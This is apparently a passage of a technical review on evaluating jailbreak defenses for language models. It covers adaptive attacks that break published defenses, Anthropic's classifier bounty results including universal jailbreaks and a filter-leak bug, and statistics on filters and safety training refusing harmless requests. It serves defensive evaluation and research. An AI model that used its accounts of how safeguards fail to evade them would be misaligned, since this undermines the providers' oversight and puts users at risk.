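Later work by some of the same researchers found similar trade-offs for robots. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Jailbreak Guardrails for Embodied Agents*, tested six guardrails on the same simulated household robot, so that any differences would come from the guardrail. No guardrail was best on protection, usability and speed together. They also measured how often the robot actually caused the harm, which can rank guardrails differently from how often they miss an attack. With GPT-4o planning the robot's actions, harm occurred in 47.7% of attacks without a guardrail. With RoboGuard, harm occurred in only 23.9% of attacks, although it failed to intervene in 82.1%.

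### Nineteen attacks and fifteen defenses

CASCADE, published by Luo and Han in September 2026, is a larger comparison that covers 19 attacks, 15 defenses, and combinations of defenses. To make the comparison fair, it let every attacker control only the user's message and gave attacks of the same type the same number of attempts. The attacks selected for testing against the defenses kept the same budgets.

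Luo and Han measured how the defenses affected answer quality before running any attacks. They grouped similar configurations and kept the four that did best in each group. They had considered a fixed limit, such as a 10% loss of quality, but decided it would be hard to justify because AlpacaEval only measures quality relative to another model. This selection eliminated four of the 15 defenses, including SmoothLLM, so the results can't show whether any of the eliminated defenses would have stopped enough attacks to make up for the loss of quality.

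| Defense used alone | Relative reduction in attack success | Change in answer quality |
|---|---|---|
| WildGuard on inputs | 79.9% | −9.6% |
| WildGuard on outputs | 70.8% | −6.8% |
| GPT-OSS-Safeguard on inputs | 70.1% | −6.7% |
| GuardReasoner on outputs | 67.2% | −8.3% |
| Llama Guard 3 on outputs | 67.0% | −4.1% |
| Prompt Guard 2 on inputs | 54.0% | −0.8% |
| Self-Reminder | 18.1% | −6.7% |
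| RPO (adds a learned suffix) | 2.2% | −16.3% |

Filters did much better here than changes to the prompt. RPO stopped almost no attacks and had the largest loss of quality in the table. Among the filters, WildGuard on inputs stopped the most attacks, while Prompt Guard 2 barely affected answers, so the choice depends on what the provider values.

The two columns come from different models. The attacks ran on Vicuna and GPT-3.5, which Luo and Han chose partly because these models fail more often. The quality scores come from Llama-3.1-8B, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-4o. No model in the table was tested for both security gain and loss of quality, so a provider would need to test both on its own model.

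Combining defenses gave larger reductions. The strongest recommended combination cut attack success by 97.4%, but its filters totaled 43.1 billion parameters and added 2.16 seconds to the average response. Filtering inputs with both Prompt Guard 2 and WildGuard cut attack success by 86.7%, with 7.1 billion parameters and no added delay.

The three recommended combinations also worked well on the newer models GPT-5.4-mini and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, but which one looked least intrusive depended on the harmless requests used to test them. On GPT-5.4-mini, the two-filter combination refused 1.2% of XSTest's borderline prompts and lowered AlpacaEval quality by 6.3%, while a four-filter combination refused 8.0% of the borderline prompts but lowered quality by only 1.9%. The two combinations reduced attack success by similar amounts.

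Luo and Han tested only their own recommended combinations on the newer models, because they had no comparable combinations from other researchers. Their test therefore doesn't show whether these combinations would beat rival defenses on those models.

### Adaptive attacks

Most of these comparisons use attacks that researchers designed before they saw the defense. Such attacks tend to make a defense look stronger than it is, because its developers may have trained or adjusted it using the same or similar attacks, and because a real attacker who gets blocked can change approach. An adaptive attack, which is designed with knowledge of the defense, usually gives a better estimate of how well the defense would withstand a determined attacker.

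*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 defenses against jailbreaks and prompt injections. The developers of most of these defenses had reported attack success rates near zero, but attacks adapted to each defense raised the rates above 90% for most. The researchers checked the successes by hand, so judge errors are unlikely to explain the rise. They also ran a competition with more than 500 people. On a selected set of defenses and tasks, the competitors together succeeded every time, compared with 69% for an automated attack.

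Fixed attacks are still useful tests because many people who try to jailbreak a chatbot copy a prompt they found online. Nasr and colleagues acknowledge that filters can stop some unsophisticated attacks. A low success rate on a fixed set is therefore reasonable evidence that a defense protects against reused prompts, but a paper should claim no more than that.

When researchers compare defenses, they have to run adaptive attacks on the rivals as well as on the new method. Suppose these are the true attack success rates:

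| | Fixed attacks | Adaptive attacks |
|---|---|---|
| New defense | 5% | 60% |
| Rival | 8% | 40% |

If another team has already published an adaptive attack on the rival, the new defense's developers could cite that attack's 40% success rate next to the 5% that fixed attacks achieved against their own defense. Their defense would look eight times better, even though it is weaker against a determined attacker. Conversely, developers who test their own defense with adaptive attacks and rival defenses with fixed ones will make their own work look worse than it is.

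Results from separate adaptive attacks can't be used to rank defenses either. Nasr and colleagues tested four filters and broke three of them more than 90% of the time and the fourth, PIGuard, 71% of the time. PIGuard may be stronger, or the attack may have suited it less well. The researchers caution that their rates may not be comparable across defenses because they followed each defense's original test procedure.

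Comparisons between defenses also depend on the attackers' effort, since a team may try harder to break a rival's defense than its own. In *Revisiting JBShield*, Derya and Sunar (2026) used an adaptive attack to raise the success rate against an existing defense from a reported 0% to an average of 46.2%. They then proposed a new defense, against which their best adaptive attack succeeded 7% of the time. They were right to test both defenses adaptively, but an independent team's failure to break the new one would be stronger evidence.

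To compare defenses fairly under adaptive attack, attackers should have the same knowledge of every defense and the same limits on time, queries and computation. Wang, Hughes and colleagues, for example, set a limit of $2,000 worth of queries to the model for each attack. The testers should also agree in advance when to stop, so that they don't give up on one defense after a day and work on another for a month. Even then, the result is only the highest success rate these attackers reached, and better attackers might succeed more often against either defense.

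Matching refusal rates across defenses also takes more work when testing is adaptive. With fixed attacks, testers can save each filter's scores and work out the results for any threshold afterward. An adaptive attacker would change the attack when the threshold changed, so testers have to repeat the attack at every threshold they want to compare.

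## How the baseline changes the results for Constitutional Classifiers

Anthropic has published enough detail about its Constitutional Classifiers, a family of filters, for readers to recalculate the main results against several baselines. Sharma and colleagues described the first generation in January 2025, and Cunningham and colleagues the second a year later. These results are mostly the company's own, since Anthropic built the filters, organized the tests and sells the models that the filters protect.

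The developers start with a constitution, a written list of rules about what to block and what to allow. The chemical-weapons version lists purifying restricted chemicals as blocked and explaining high-school chemistry as allowed. A helpful-only model writes requests and answers for each rule, and the developers create more examples by translating and rewording these and adding known jailbreak techniques. They then train an input filter and an output filter on the examples. The output filter can stop an answer partway through.

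### Four versions of the 2025 system

The 2025 abstract reports that an "early" version of the filters withstood more than 3,000 hours of human attacks and that an "enhanced" version added only 0.38 percentage points of refusals. Those two labels are the abstract's only indication that the results come from different versions.

| Version | Subjects blocked | Attack test | Refusals |
|---|---|---|---|
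| Prototype | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons | 183 active participants, no universal jailbreak | about 44% of Claude.ai traffic |
| Improved version | Same | Replayed prompts from the prototype's test | about 1.74% of traffic |
| Chemical-weapons version | Chemical weapons | 10,000 synthetic attacks, success cut from 86% to 4.4% | 0.38 points added |
| Public demo | Chemical weapons | 339 participants, one universal jailbreak | not reported |

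The version that withstood the human attackers therefore refused almost half of ordinary traffic. Sharma and colleagues say this in the body of the paper and call the rate impractical. The improved version did better than the prototype on the replayed prompts, but the participants had written those prompts to beat the prototype and could not adapt them to the improved version.

"No universal jailbreak" is also a narrow result, because a strategy counted only if it worked on all ten test questions. In nine of the 113 reports participants submitted, the defended model answered at least seven questions with half the detail of an unrestricted model. The programmer Simon Willison objected at the time that a partial jailbreak would still reveal worrying gaps. Cunningham and colleagues later adopted a measure that partly addresses this objection, counting an attack as a high-risk vulnerability if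 it gets the model to answer at least six of eight questions.

One report at first appeared to contain a universal jailbreak. Sharma and colleagues traced it to a software error that let up to 128 more tokens through after the output filter had flagged an answer, and did not count it. Excluding it is reasonable in a test of the filters, but a real attacker could have used the error, so a test of the whole deployment should count it.

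### Two attack sets

Sharma and colleagues measured attack success on synthetic attacks and on a random tenth of the prompts from the human test. The starting rates were very different:

| Attacks | Safety-trained model | With both filters | Absolute reduction | Relative reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic | 86% | 4.4% | 81.6 points | 94.9% |
| Human | 14% | 0.5% | 13.5 points | 96.4% |

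The synthetic attacks started at 86% partly because the researchers had removed prompts that failed even against a helpful-only model. They did not screen the human prompts this way, and only about 16% of those succeeded against the helpful-only model. Sharma and colleagues think this rate was low because participants often changed the meaning of a question to get it past the filters, so even a full answer no longer contained the harmful information.

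The absolute reduction is six times as large on the synthetic attacks, but the relative reductions are almost equal. The two rows come from different versions of the filters and different scoring rules, so the close match is partly luck. Both results still support the claim that the filters stop roughly 95% of attacks that would otherwise succeed, at least when the attacks are fixed in advance.

Anthropic has used "95%" for both of the quantities that researchers call the defense success rate. In its 2025 announcement, 95% is the share of all jailbreak attempts that failed. In *next generation constitutional classifiers*, it is the relative reduction in the jailbreak success rate. On the human prompts, the share that failed would be 99.5% and the relative reduction would be 96.4%.

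The 4.4% may also be slightly low. Sharma and colleagues scored complete answers, but an output filter can stop an answer after the user has already seen something harmful. They checked for this separately and found it in 1.17% of attempts. Counting those as successful jailbreaks would raise the rate to about 5.6%, and the relative reduction would still be over 93%.

### Nineteen conversations

Sharma and colleagues measured over-refusal on a random sample of 5,000 Claude.ai conversations, so an increase of 0.38 percentage points is 19 conversations. Anthropic's announcement described the increase as not statistically significant, but its significance depends on how the comparison is made.

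Suppose the model without filters refused 1% of the conversations, compared with 1.38% with filters. Both rates came from the same sample of 5,000, and a filter can only add refusals. If the researchers ran the filters on the same answers they used for the baseline, the filters blocked 19 conversations that the model would have answered. The 95% confidence interval for the difference is then about 0.2 to 0.6 points, so the filters did increase refusals, but only slightly. With two separate samples of 5,000, the interval would run from just below zero to about 0.8 points.

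The filters also affect people who ask about chemistry more than the average suggests. Sharma and colleagues collected 1,000 chemistry conversations from WildChat, a public set of ChatGPT logs. The model refused 3.6% of them by itself and the filters blocked another 3.4%, nearly doubling the total. That increase was about nine times as large as the one in general traffic. The filters wrongly blocked 1.5% of the chemistry questions in MMLU, an exam-style benchmark, and 26% of the much harder chemistry questions in GPQA, another such benchmark.

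### The public demo

In February 2025, Anthropic invited the public to attack a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet with chemical-weapons filters. Nobody got through all eight questions in the first five days, but four participants did in the last two. Anthropic judged one of their strategies universal and another borderline, and it paid the four a total of $55,000.

The apparent success rate depends on who counts as a participant. Anthropic counts only the 339 people who got past the first question, so the four who succeeded are 1.2% of participants. They are 0.03% of the 13,960 people who tried the demo. Anthropic chose the smaller group to approximate people with jailbreaking experience, which is the stricter comparison for the filters. Neither percentage estimates the chance that a determined expert would succeed, since most people probably gave up early.

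Time is a better guide to the difficulty. Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025) estimates that each of the four needed at least 33 hours, and 50 on average. Participants had an automatic grader that told them whether an answer was detailed enough, and Anthropic did not repair the filters during the week. A real attacker would usually have neither advantage. But the company acknowledges that the filters it later deployed were smaller and had a lower target for false positives, so they may have been easier to beat than the demo's.

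### The 2026 system against four baselines

Cunningham and colleagues describe three newer designs, each building on the one before. An exchange classifier reads the answer together with the request, which helps it recognize harmful answers written in code words. A two-stage cascade sends everything through a cheap filter and passes only the suspicious 10% or so to a better one. The production-grade system replaces the cheap filter with a probe that reads the protected model's internal activity at almost no cost, and about 5.5% of traffic goes on to the second stage. The researchers compare all three with their own implementation of the first generation:

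| System | Relative computation | Share of production traffic refused | High-risk vulnerabilities per million attack queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last generation | 100 | 0.073% | 18.7 |
| Exchange classifier | 150 | 0.038% | 8.8 |
| Two-stage cascade | 27.8 | 0.036% | 8.8 |
| Production-grade system | 3.5 | 0.050% | 5.1 |

Choosing a different row as the baseline changes the production-grade system's results as follows. The top row uses the refusal rate published in 2025.

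| Baseline | Computation | Refusals | Vulnerabilities per query |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published 2025 system | no common measure | 87% lower | tested differently |
| Last generation, re-measured | 29 times lower | 32% lower | 73% lower |
| Exchange classifier | 43 times lower | 32% higher | 43% lower |
| Two-stage cascade | 8 times lower | 39% higher | 42% lower |

The abstract's 40-fold reduction in compute comes from comparing the new system with the exchange classifier. That classifier used 50% more compute than the system it replaced, which makes it the most flattering baseline available for compute. For refusals, Anthropic's web announcement uses the published rate of 0.38% as the baseline, which is the most flattering one for that measure. If the exchange classifier were the baseline for both measures, the claim would be that the new system uses 43 times less compute and refuses a third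 more often.

The headline results also changed between versions of the paper. An earlier abstract by Cunningham and colleagues featured the two-stage cascade, with a 5.4-fold compute saving and a refusal rate of 0.036%. The version published at ICLR reports a 40-fold saving and a rate of 0.05%. Adding the probe greatly reduced the compute needed, but the reported refusal rate rose from 36 to 50 per 100,000 requests, a trade-off many providers would accept.

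The 43-fold reduction in compute is the product of three factors. Updating the main filter with a newer model and more efficient software accounts for a factor of about 3, the rest of the change to a two-stage design for about 1.8, and the probe for about 8. The factor of 3 may have little to do with the new design, because similar engineering might have reduced the old filters' compute too. If it had cut the last generation's compute to a third, the production-grade system would use about 10 times less compute than that generation, instead of 29 times less.

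The published overhead percentages have different denominators. The 23.7% in the 2025 paper is an estimate, based on Anthropic's API prices, of the overhead relative to the cost of running Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Anthropic's figure of roughly 1% for the new system is for traffic on Claude Opus 4.0, even though the system was guarding Claude Sonnet 4.5. Dividing 23.7 by 1 therefore does not show how much the new system saves over the old filters.

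### Why the refusal rates differ in kind

The 87% drop compares two numbers that Anthropic obtained in different ways:

| | 0.38 points (2025) | 0.050% (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| What it measures | Refusals added to the model's own | Everything the filter flagged |
| Unit | Conversations | Queries |
| Sample | 5,000 | A month of traffic |
| Protected model | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Claude Sonnet 4.5 |

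Like Anthropic's figure for Fable 5, the flag rate includes correct blocks. It also includes requests that the model would have refused anyway, so on this point the comparison is unfair to the new system. Anthropic's announcement describes the 0.05% as a refusal rate on harmless queries, but the paper defines it as a share of all queries.

The difference in units probably works the other way, because one blocked request is enough to interrupt a whole conversation.

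The 0.050% also comes from a shadow deployment, in which the filter scored real traffic from December 1, 2025 to January 1, 2026 without blocking anything. Users who are really blocked may rephrase and get blocked again, or they may leave, and a shadow test captures neither reaction. The other three rates come from the first week after each system went into service. (A figure caption describes all four as first-week rates, which doesn't match the month given in the text.)

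The filters may not have covered the same subjects either. According to Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), the filters the company introduced with Claude Opus 4 initially looked only for biological weapons. If any of the first-week rates date from that period, they come from a filter that covered fewer subjects than the later one, and the later filter's higher rate would be less surprising.

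The re-measured last-generation system gives the best evidence of how much the new design itself reduced refusals. It has the same two-filter structure as the 2025 system, but its refusal rate was 0.073% rather than 0.38%. The new design's rate was 0.050%, which is 0.33 percentage points below the 2025 figure. Of that drop, 0.307 points (93%) is the difference between the two measurements of the old design. Stricter limits on false positives, different subjects and different ways of counting could all have contributed to this difference. Only the remaining 0.023 points separate the old design from the new one, and those two measurements also came from different months and models.

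Cunningham and colleagues set the previous-generation system and the exchange classifier to the same refusal rate on WildChat, 0.1%. On production traffic, the previous-generation system still refused requests at nearly twice the rate of the exchange classifier, 0.073% compared with 0.038%. For the two-stage cascade, the researchers applied the 0.1% setting only to the second filter, and they don't give a WildChat refusal rate for the whole production-grade system.

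An overall rate this low can also hide a problem for scientists, as it did in 2025. Cunningham and colleagues mention that the probe flagged harmless scientific requests more often than the separate filters did, but they give no figure. The probe's score gets slightly more than half the weight in the production-grade system's final decision on suspicious traffic, so a refusal rate for chemistry and biology questions would be especially useful.

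### Thirteen vulnerabilities against one

Participants in Anthropic's bounty programs found 13 high-risk vulnerabilities in the previous generation using 695,000 queries, and one in the production-grade system using 198,000. The rate per query is 73% lower for the new system, but this figure is very uncertain because participants found only one vulnerability in it.

If the two systems were equally hard to break, each of the 14 vulnerabilities would have had a 198/893 chance, or 22.2%, of turning up in the new one. The probability that at most one of them would do so is

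0.778^14 + 14 × 0.222 × 0.778^13 ≈ 0.030 + 0.119 = 0.149

A result at least this favorable would happen by luck about 15% of the time. The 95% confidence interval for the new system's rate runs from more than 99% below the old system's rate to 80% above it.

The same test gives p = 0.25 for the exchange classifier (2 vulnerabilities in 226,000 queries) and p = 0.11 for the two-stage cascade (5 in 569,000). Pooling all three newer systems gives 8 in 993,000, and p falls to about 0.045. This is modest evidence that reading requests and answers together makes a filter harder to beat, as one would expect from how the old filters failed. But pooling is a choice made after seeing the results, and the test treats queries as independent. One skilled person may send thousands of related queries while developing a single attack, so the real uncertainty is larger.

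The test conditions changed as well. For the two later systems, Anthropic:

- replaced four of the eight questions
- gave participants the old questions and their scoring rubrics for practice
- stopped charging queries against a credit allowance
- raised the top reward to $35,000 and paid more for universal attacks and less for partial ones.

Practice material and a bigger prize should make success more likely. Free queries could lower the rate per query by encouraging people to send more, and smaller rewards for partial attacks could discourage people from reporting attacks that answer six or seven questions, which still count as high-risk vulnerabilities. Nobody can tell from the published figures which effect was larger. The systems also guarded different models, though Cunningham and colleagues argue that this matters little because the filters provide most of the protection.

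The absence of a universal jailbreak is not strong evidence of progress either. Four of the last generation's 13 vulnerabilities yielded answers to all eight questions. If the new system were no better, there would still be a 37% chance (0.778^4) of finding none of those four in it. The two-stage cascade's bounty program also produced no universal jailbreak, but experts outside the program then found some, using automated tools and a lot of effort.

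Discovery times have a similar problem. The production-grade system's one vulnerability took 30 hours to find, which the paper presents as the highest minimum of the four systems. But the minimum of 13 discovery times will usually be lower than a single time drawn from the same range. The two-stage cascade looks slightly better by average discovery time, at 33 hours.

### What holds under every baseline

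The saving in computation does not depend on the choice of baseline. The production-grade system uses at least 8 times less computation than any other system in the comparison, and the gap is too large for differences in traffic to explain. The first generation's effect on fixed attacks is also robust, with a relative reduction of around 95% on two very different attack sets.

All four re-measured systems refused less than 0.1% of production traffic, so over-refusal is rare for the average user of any of them. The newest system refuses anywhere from 87% less to 39% more than its predecessors, depending on which one is the baseline. These rates don't apply to the later Claude Fable 5 filters, which cover more subjects and block far more.

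The gain in robustness over the previous generation is plausible but unproven. All three newer systems had lower vulnerability rates, but each difference on its own could be due to chance. A direct test would give the same participants a newer system and the previous one at the same time, with the same questions and rewards, without telling them which was which.

Most of these recalculations are possible only because Anthropic published the raw counts, the changes to the bounty program, the prototype's 44% and the re-measured refusal rate of its older design. That rate, 0.073%, makes the new system's improvement in refusals look much smaller than the 87% in the announcement, and Anthropic printed it in the paper's main table.

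## What defense papers and model release reports disclose

Anthropic published more raw counts for its classifiers than most defense developers do. The difference is hard to quantify because no one seems to have audited what defense papers report. The closest thing to an audit is a comparison in the May 2026 survey by Xu and colleagues, and its main figure is easy to misread.

The survey's finding that 20 of 28 earlier works judged attacks by success rate alone covers benchmarks, frameworks and other surveys, not papers that propose defenses. It also concerns only how those works measured attacks. The 20 works did not check whether an attack succeeds consistently, carries over to other models, disrupts the model's internal activity or takes much computation. (The entries in the survey's comparison table add up to 18, but the difference hardly matters.)

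The same comparison has separate columns for defenses, and counting their entries gives a better idea of how often costs go unmeasured:

| What the work measures about defenses | Works, out of 28 |
|---|---|
| Reduction in attack success | 14 |
| Performance on ordinary tasks | 5 |
| Extra computation, time or memory | 5 |
| All three | 3 |

Over-refusal is not one of the three measures. Xu and colleagues define utility preservation as the change in a model's performance on ordinary tasks, so a benchmark could cover all three without testing the model on any borderline prompts.

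The survey also describes 20 defenses, sorted by how they work and where they add overhead. SmoothLLM (2023) runs the model several times for each request, Self-Reminder (2023) runs it once, and the overhead of circuit breakers (2024) is in training. A single "overhead" figure would therefore mean something different for each.

Circuit breakers can also make a model less useful in a way that refusal tests miss. Coalson and Hong describe the method as steering harmful internal states toward nonsensical text. If a harmless question triggers it, the user may get gibberish, and keyword matching would count that as an answer because it contains no refusal phrase. Tests of this kind of defense therefore need to count unusable answers as well as refusals.

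In *How Jailbreak Defenses Work and Ensemble?*, Long, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested 28 defenses and combinations of defenses on LLaVA-1.5, a model that reads images as well as text. Safety reminders and retraining mostly made the model more likely to refuse all requests, an effect they call a safety shift. Rewriting the user's query more often widened the gap between how likely the model was to refuse harmful requests and harmless ones.

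On one test set, retraining the smaller LLaVA model on safety examples raised the share of harmful requests it withstood from 14% to 50%, but also raised the share of harmless requests it failed to answer from 3% to 12%. Analyzing the intent of each query instead raised the share of harmful requests withstood only to 20%, but lowered the share of harmless requests left unanswered to 1%. A paper that reported only the results for harmful requests would make retraining look better than intent analysis in every way.

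### Nine defense papers

The table below covers nine papers dated from December 2024 to November 2026. Each proposes or adapts a defense and compares it with an undefended model or a rival defense. The defenses include retraining, prompt changes, filters and intervention in a model's internal activity. The sample is illustrative and probably makes reporting look better than it is, because papers that report very little are hard to analyze and so were less likely to be included.

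| Paper | Defense | Harmless requests | Refusals, without → with |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wang, Hughes and colleagues | Filter for one subject | 805 from AlpacaEval | 0.12% for the filter alone |
| Sharma and colleagues | Filters | 5,000 Claude.ai conversations | up 0.38 points |
| Bayoumi and colleagues, Qwen | Prompt change and self-check | 250 from XSTest | 9.6% → 19.6% |
| *Locating and Steering Refusal Beyond Attention*, RWKV-6 | Internal intervention | 100 risky-sounding prompts | 32.0% → 32.0% |
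| *Beyond the Prompt*, LLaDA-8B | Detector that reads internal activity | 180 from XSTest | 12.22% → 15.56% |
| Dang and colleagues, Llama-3.1-8B | Internal intervention | 250 from XSTest, 300 from OKTest | 5.60% → 1.43% |
| Coalson and Hong, five models | Retraining | 50 from XSTest | 7.6% → 20.4% |
| Sun and colleagues, 7B model | Retraining | one set of harmless prompts | 4.67% → 47.67%, or 22.33% with harmless training examples |
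| Latif and colleagues | Retraining | none | not measured |

Seven of the nine papers report how the defense changed refusals. Refusals rose in five of those, stayed the same in one and fell in one. Four papers used XSTest, but with different numbers of its harmless prompts (50, 180 or 250).

Seven of the papers tested open-weight models, which researchers usually run without a provider's filters. Those results can show how much a defense adds to the model, and sometimes how it compares with other defenses, but not how much it would add to a commercial service that already has filters.

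The oldest paper in the table tested over-refusal only on ordinary requests. Wang, Hughes and colleagues' filter, which covers only bomb-making, refused one of AlpacaEval's 805 requests (95% confidence interval about 0.02% to 0.7%), so it would rarely refuse the average user's requests. But ordinary requests seldom mention explosives. The refusal rate might be very different for a chemistry teacher, a demolition engineer or a historian of the Second World War, and a few hundred questions of the kind they ask would have tested this filter better than AlpacaEval did.

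### Fail-closed alignment

In February 2026, Coalson and Hong published fail-closed alignment, a defense that trains a model to refuse in several independent ways. Their paper reports attack success, refusals, accuracy on six benchmarks, conversation quality and training cost for five models and four other defenses. Average benchmark accuracy fell from 63.4% to 62.9%.

The weak point is the measurement of over-refusal. The paper's headline figure is that the defended models complied with 88.5% of harmless prompts on average. This combines 50 borderline prompts from XSTest with 1,000 ordinary ones from Alpaca, a set of everyday instructions, and gives the two sets equal weight:

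| Harmless prompts | Undefended | Defended |
|---|---|---|
| XSTest | 92.4% | 79.6% |
| Alpaca | 98.4% | 97.5% |
| Equal weight to each set | 95.4% | 88.5% |
| Equal weight to each prompt | 98.1% | 96.6% |

All four rows are correct, but they suggest anything from a barely noticeable loss to one that would annoy many users. The XSTest average also hides large differences between models. These are the numbers of prompts, out of 50, that each model answered:

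| Model | Undefended | Defended |
|---|---|---|
| Llama2-7B | 36 | 23 |
| Llama3-8B | 49 | 46 |
| Gemma2-2B | 49 | 44 |
| Gemma2-9B | 50 | 38 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 47 | 48 |

With so few prompts, the refusal rates are imprecise. The defended Gemma2-9B refused 24% of them, with a 95% confidence interval of about 14% to 37%. Coalson and Hong were much more careful about uncertainty in the attack results, where they recalculated the average attack success rate on 10,000 random resamples of the prompts. Their lead over the best rival, LAT, was 0.44 percentage points, just short of statistical significance. Their lead over LAT on XSTest is far larger (79.6% of prompts answered compared with 61.2%), but they report no interval for it in the main results.

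The test used only 50 prompts because the researchers had put the other 200 harmless XSTest prompts into the training data. Keeping the two groups separate was right, but the test prompts come from the same ten categories as the training prompts. If the rival defenses didn't train on XSTest, some of the advantage over them could come from training on similar prompts. Testing all the defenses on another set of borderline prompts, such as PHTest, would show how much.

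Keyword matching is a problem here for a similar reason. The researchers used it both to count refusals and to remove them from the harmless training examples, so the answers the model learned from in those examples contained none of the listed phrases. If the model evades a question in other words, the test counts the evasion as an answer.

The paper reports results for a range of operating points, which is rarer than a large test set. During training, a weight controls how strongly the model has to stick to its original answers on harmless prompts. Raising this weight from 0 to 2 on Gemma2-2B increased compliance with harmless prompts from 40.8% to 94.5%, while the average success rate of the four strongest attacks rose only from 0.1% to 1.8%. A developer who cares more about over-refusal can see roughly how much a different setting would weaken security.

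Another experiment suggests that this defense need not cause as many refusals as the main results show. Training Gemma2-9B with LoRA instead of retraining all the weights raised its average compliance over the two prompt sets from 86.1% to 94.4%, while attack success stayed about the same. Even if the LoRA version answered every Alpaca prompt, it must have answered at least 45 of the 50 XSTest prompts to reach that average, compared with 38 after full retraining.

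### TERM

Dang and colleagues tested their defense, TERM, on every harmless prompt in XSTest and on 300 more from OKTest, a similar set, with GPT-4o as the judge. They also plotted attacks stopped against harmless prompts refused, with one point for each defense, so a reader can see at once which defenses buy security with refusals. These are five of the nine points for Llama-3.1-8B:

| Defense | Attacks stopped | Harmless prompts refused |
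|---|---|---|
| None | 38.14% | 5.60% |
| CAST | 63.43% | 5.00% |
| InferAligner | 71.86% | 19.53% |
| AdaSteer | 91.86% | 2.13% |
| TERM | 97.00% | 1.43% |

InferAligner stops more attacks than CAST but refuses almost four times as many harmless prompts. TERM outperforms every rival on both measures, on this model and the other two main models. However, its over-refusal rate converts to 8 of the 550 prompts, compared with 12 for AdaSteer, a difference that could easily be chance.

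The choice of baselines also favors TERM. All seven, like TERM, work while the model generates its answer, so the comparison leaves out separate filters such as Llama Guard. Two of them, Self-CD and Surgical, were designed to reduce false refusals, so it is unsurprising that they stop fewer attacks than a defense built to stop attacks.

TERM does not always reduce over-refusal. On Qwen3-14B, refusals of XSTest prompts rose from 6 to 22 out of 250. Dang and colleagues still report an improvement on this model because their combined score subtracts the percentage of harmless prompts refused from the percentage of attacks stopped. The share of attacks stopped rose by 6.43 points and the average refusal rate by 4.53, so the score rose by 1.90. That could be a bad trade for a service where harmless requests greatly outnumber attacks. The paper also reports the two rates separately.

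The 1.2% refusal rate on XSTest may also be a best case. The researchers varied several settings on Llama-3.1-8B, including how many recent tokens the defense modifies and which layer of the model it acts on. The refusal rate depended heavily on some of these settings. It was 1.2% when the defense modified the last 8 tokens, 5.2% with 16, and 15.6% with 128. The published configuration has the lowest XSTest refusal rate in all of these experiments. If the researchers chose it by looking at those same prompts, it would probably refuse somewhat more often on new ones.

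Their capability tests show why one measure of answer quality isn't enough. On AlpacaEval, the defended models did about as well as the undefended ones. On GSM8K, a set of 1,319 school mathematics problems, Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy fell from 91.13% to 87.34%. Wrong answers rose from 117 to 167, an increase too large to attribute to chance. The paper describes general capability as comparable, which is fair for the other tests but understates the drop on GSM8K.

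The biggest gap is the lack of adaptive attacks, which Dang and colleagues leave to future work. They tested every defense on a given model with the same attack prompts. Coalson and Hong reran three of their attacks against each defended model, so their low attack success rates are stronger evidence of protection against an attacker who keeps trying, but their evidence on over-refusal is weaker than TERM's. Readers can't use these papers to choose between the two defenses, because the papers use different judges and different sets of attacks.

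### Figures that reach the abstract

*Beyond the Prompt* reports its over-refusal results thoroughly, but the abstract gives only the best of them. It states that the detector, ReFuse, keeps average benign refusals below 1% on standard benchmarks with LLaDA-8B. That rate is for ordinary questions, and the larger increase on XSTest is in the main table.

The choice of model matters too. On a newer version, LLaDA-1.5, ReFuse refused 1.48% of ordinary questions on average, and 4.44% of the science questions. On Dream-7B, its advantage over a simple safety reminder almost disappeared:

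| Defense on Dream-7B | Attack success | Ordinary questions refused | XSTest prompts refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 44.27% | 1.11% | 28.33% |
| Self-Reminder | 13.86% | 2.62% | 27.49% |
| ReFuse | 13.23% | 1.48% | 33.33% |

On LLaDA-8B, ReFuse let through far fewer attacks than Self-Reminder. On Dream-7B, the two stopped about the same share of attacks, and which one refused less depended on the type of question. ReFuse cut attack success on Dream-7B by 31 percentage points, but it also refused a third of borderline prompts, which someone who read only the abstract would not expect.

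### What release reports compare

Some defenses are part of the model's training, which makes an undefended baseline hard to get. One is deliberative alignment, in which OpenAI trains a reasoning model to think through written safety rules before it answers. Xu and colleagues list it among the methods OpenAI used for o1-mini, and nobody outside the company can run that model without it. Reports on new models therefore usually compare them with the previous model, which also differs in size, training data and general ability. A drop in refusals could come from better safety training or from a model that understands questions better.

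Anthropic described over-refusal by Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 as "very low" on prompts related to its usage policy, user wellbeing, and bias and integrity. This is consistent with the outside test in which Fable 5 blocked 36% of harmless exam questions, because all of those blocks were on biology, chemistry and medicine, which Anthropic's statement did not cover.

Anthropic ran its standard safety tests on Mythos 5.1 and compared the results with those for Mythos 5. Most customers get Fable, which has extra filters that add refusals. The Mythos tests are good evidence of how readily the model itself refuses, but they underestimate how often a Fable user will have a request refused.

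Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes the same arrangement for the November release, with two versions of one model, one with the extra filters and one without. If Anthropic sent the same harmless requests to both and published how many each version refused, readers could see how many refusals the filters add, without the problems of comparing one generation of models with another.

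Anthropic has made this kind of comparison for capability. According to *The Cage Is in the Table Now*, by the software blogger paddo (2026), Anthropic's own results show that Fable 5.1 scored 5.1 percentage points below Mythos 5.1 on Terminal-Bench, a test of command-line tasks. Anthropic attributed the gap to the cybersecurity safeguards. This is a better measure of how much the filters reduce performance than any comparison between models, but the total alone isn't enough to work out how many users the filters affect. The filters might have made the model fail 5.1% of the tasks outright, or they might have sent 51% of the tasks to a fallback model that was 10 points less accurate.

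paddo also reports that every successful attack in Anthropic's tests of the system ran on the fallback model. Scored on Fable's own answers, those tests would show no successes, even though the attacker got what they wanted from the service.

OpenAI compares GPT-6 Astra with GPT-5.6 Sol. On difficult requests drawn from production traffic and from people trying to break the model, OpenAI reports a "Pareto improvement", which means an improvement in either safety or unnecessary refusals without a decline in the other. OpenAI reports gains on both, but the term does not indicate their size. Cutting unnecessary refusals from 10% to 9.9% would qualify, and so would cutting them from 10% to 1%. Because OpenAI chose difficult requests, even an exact refusal rate would not show how often an ordinary user gets refused.

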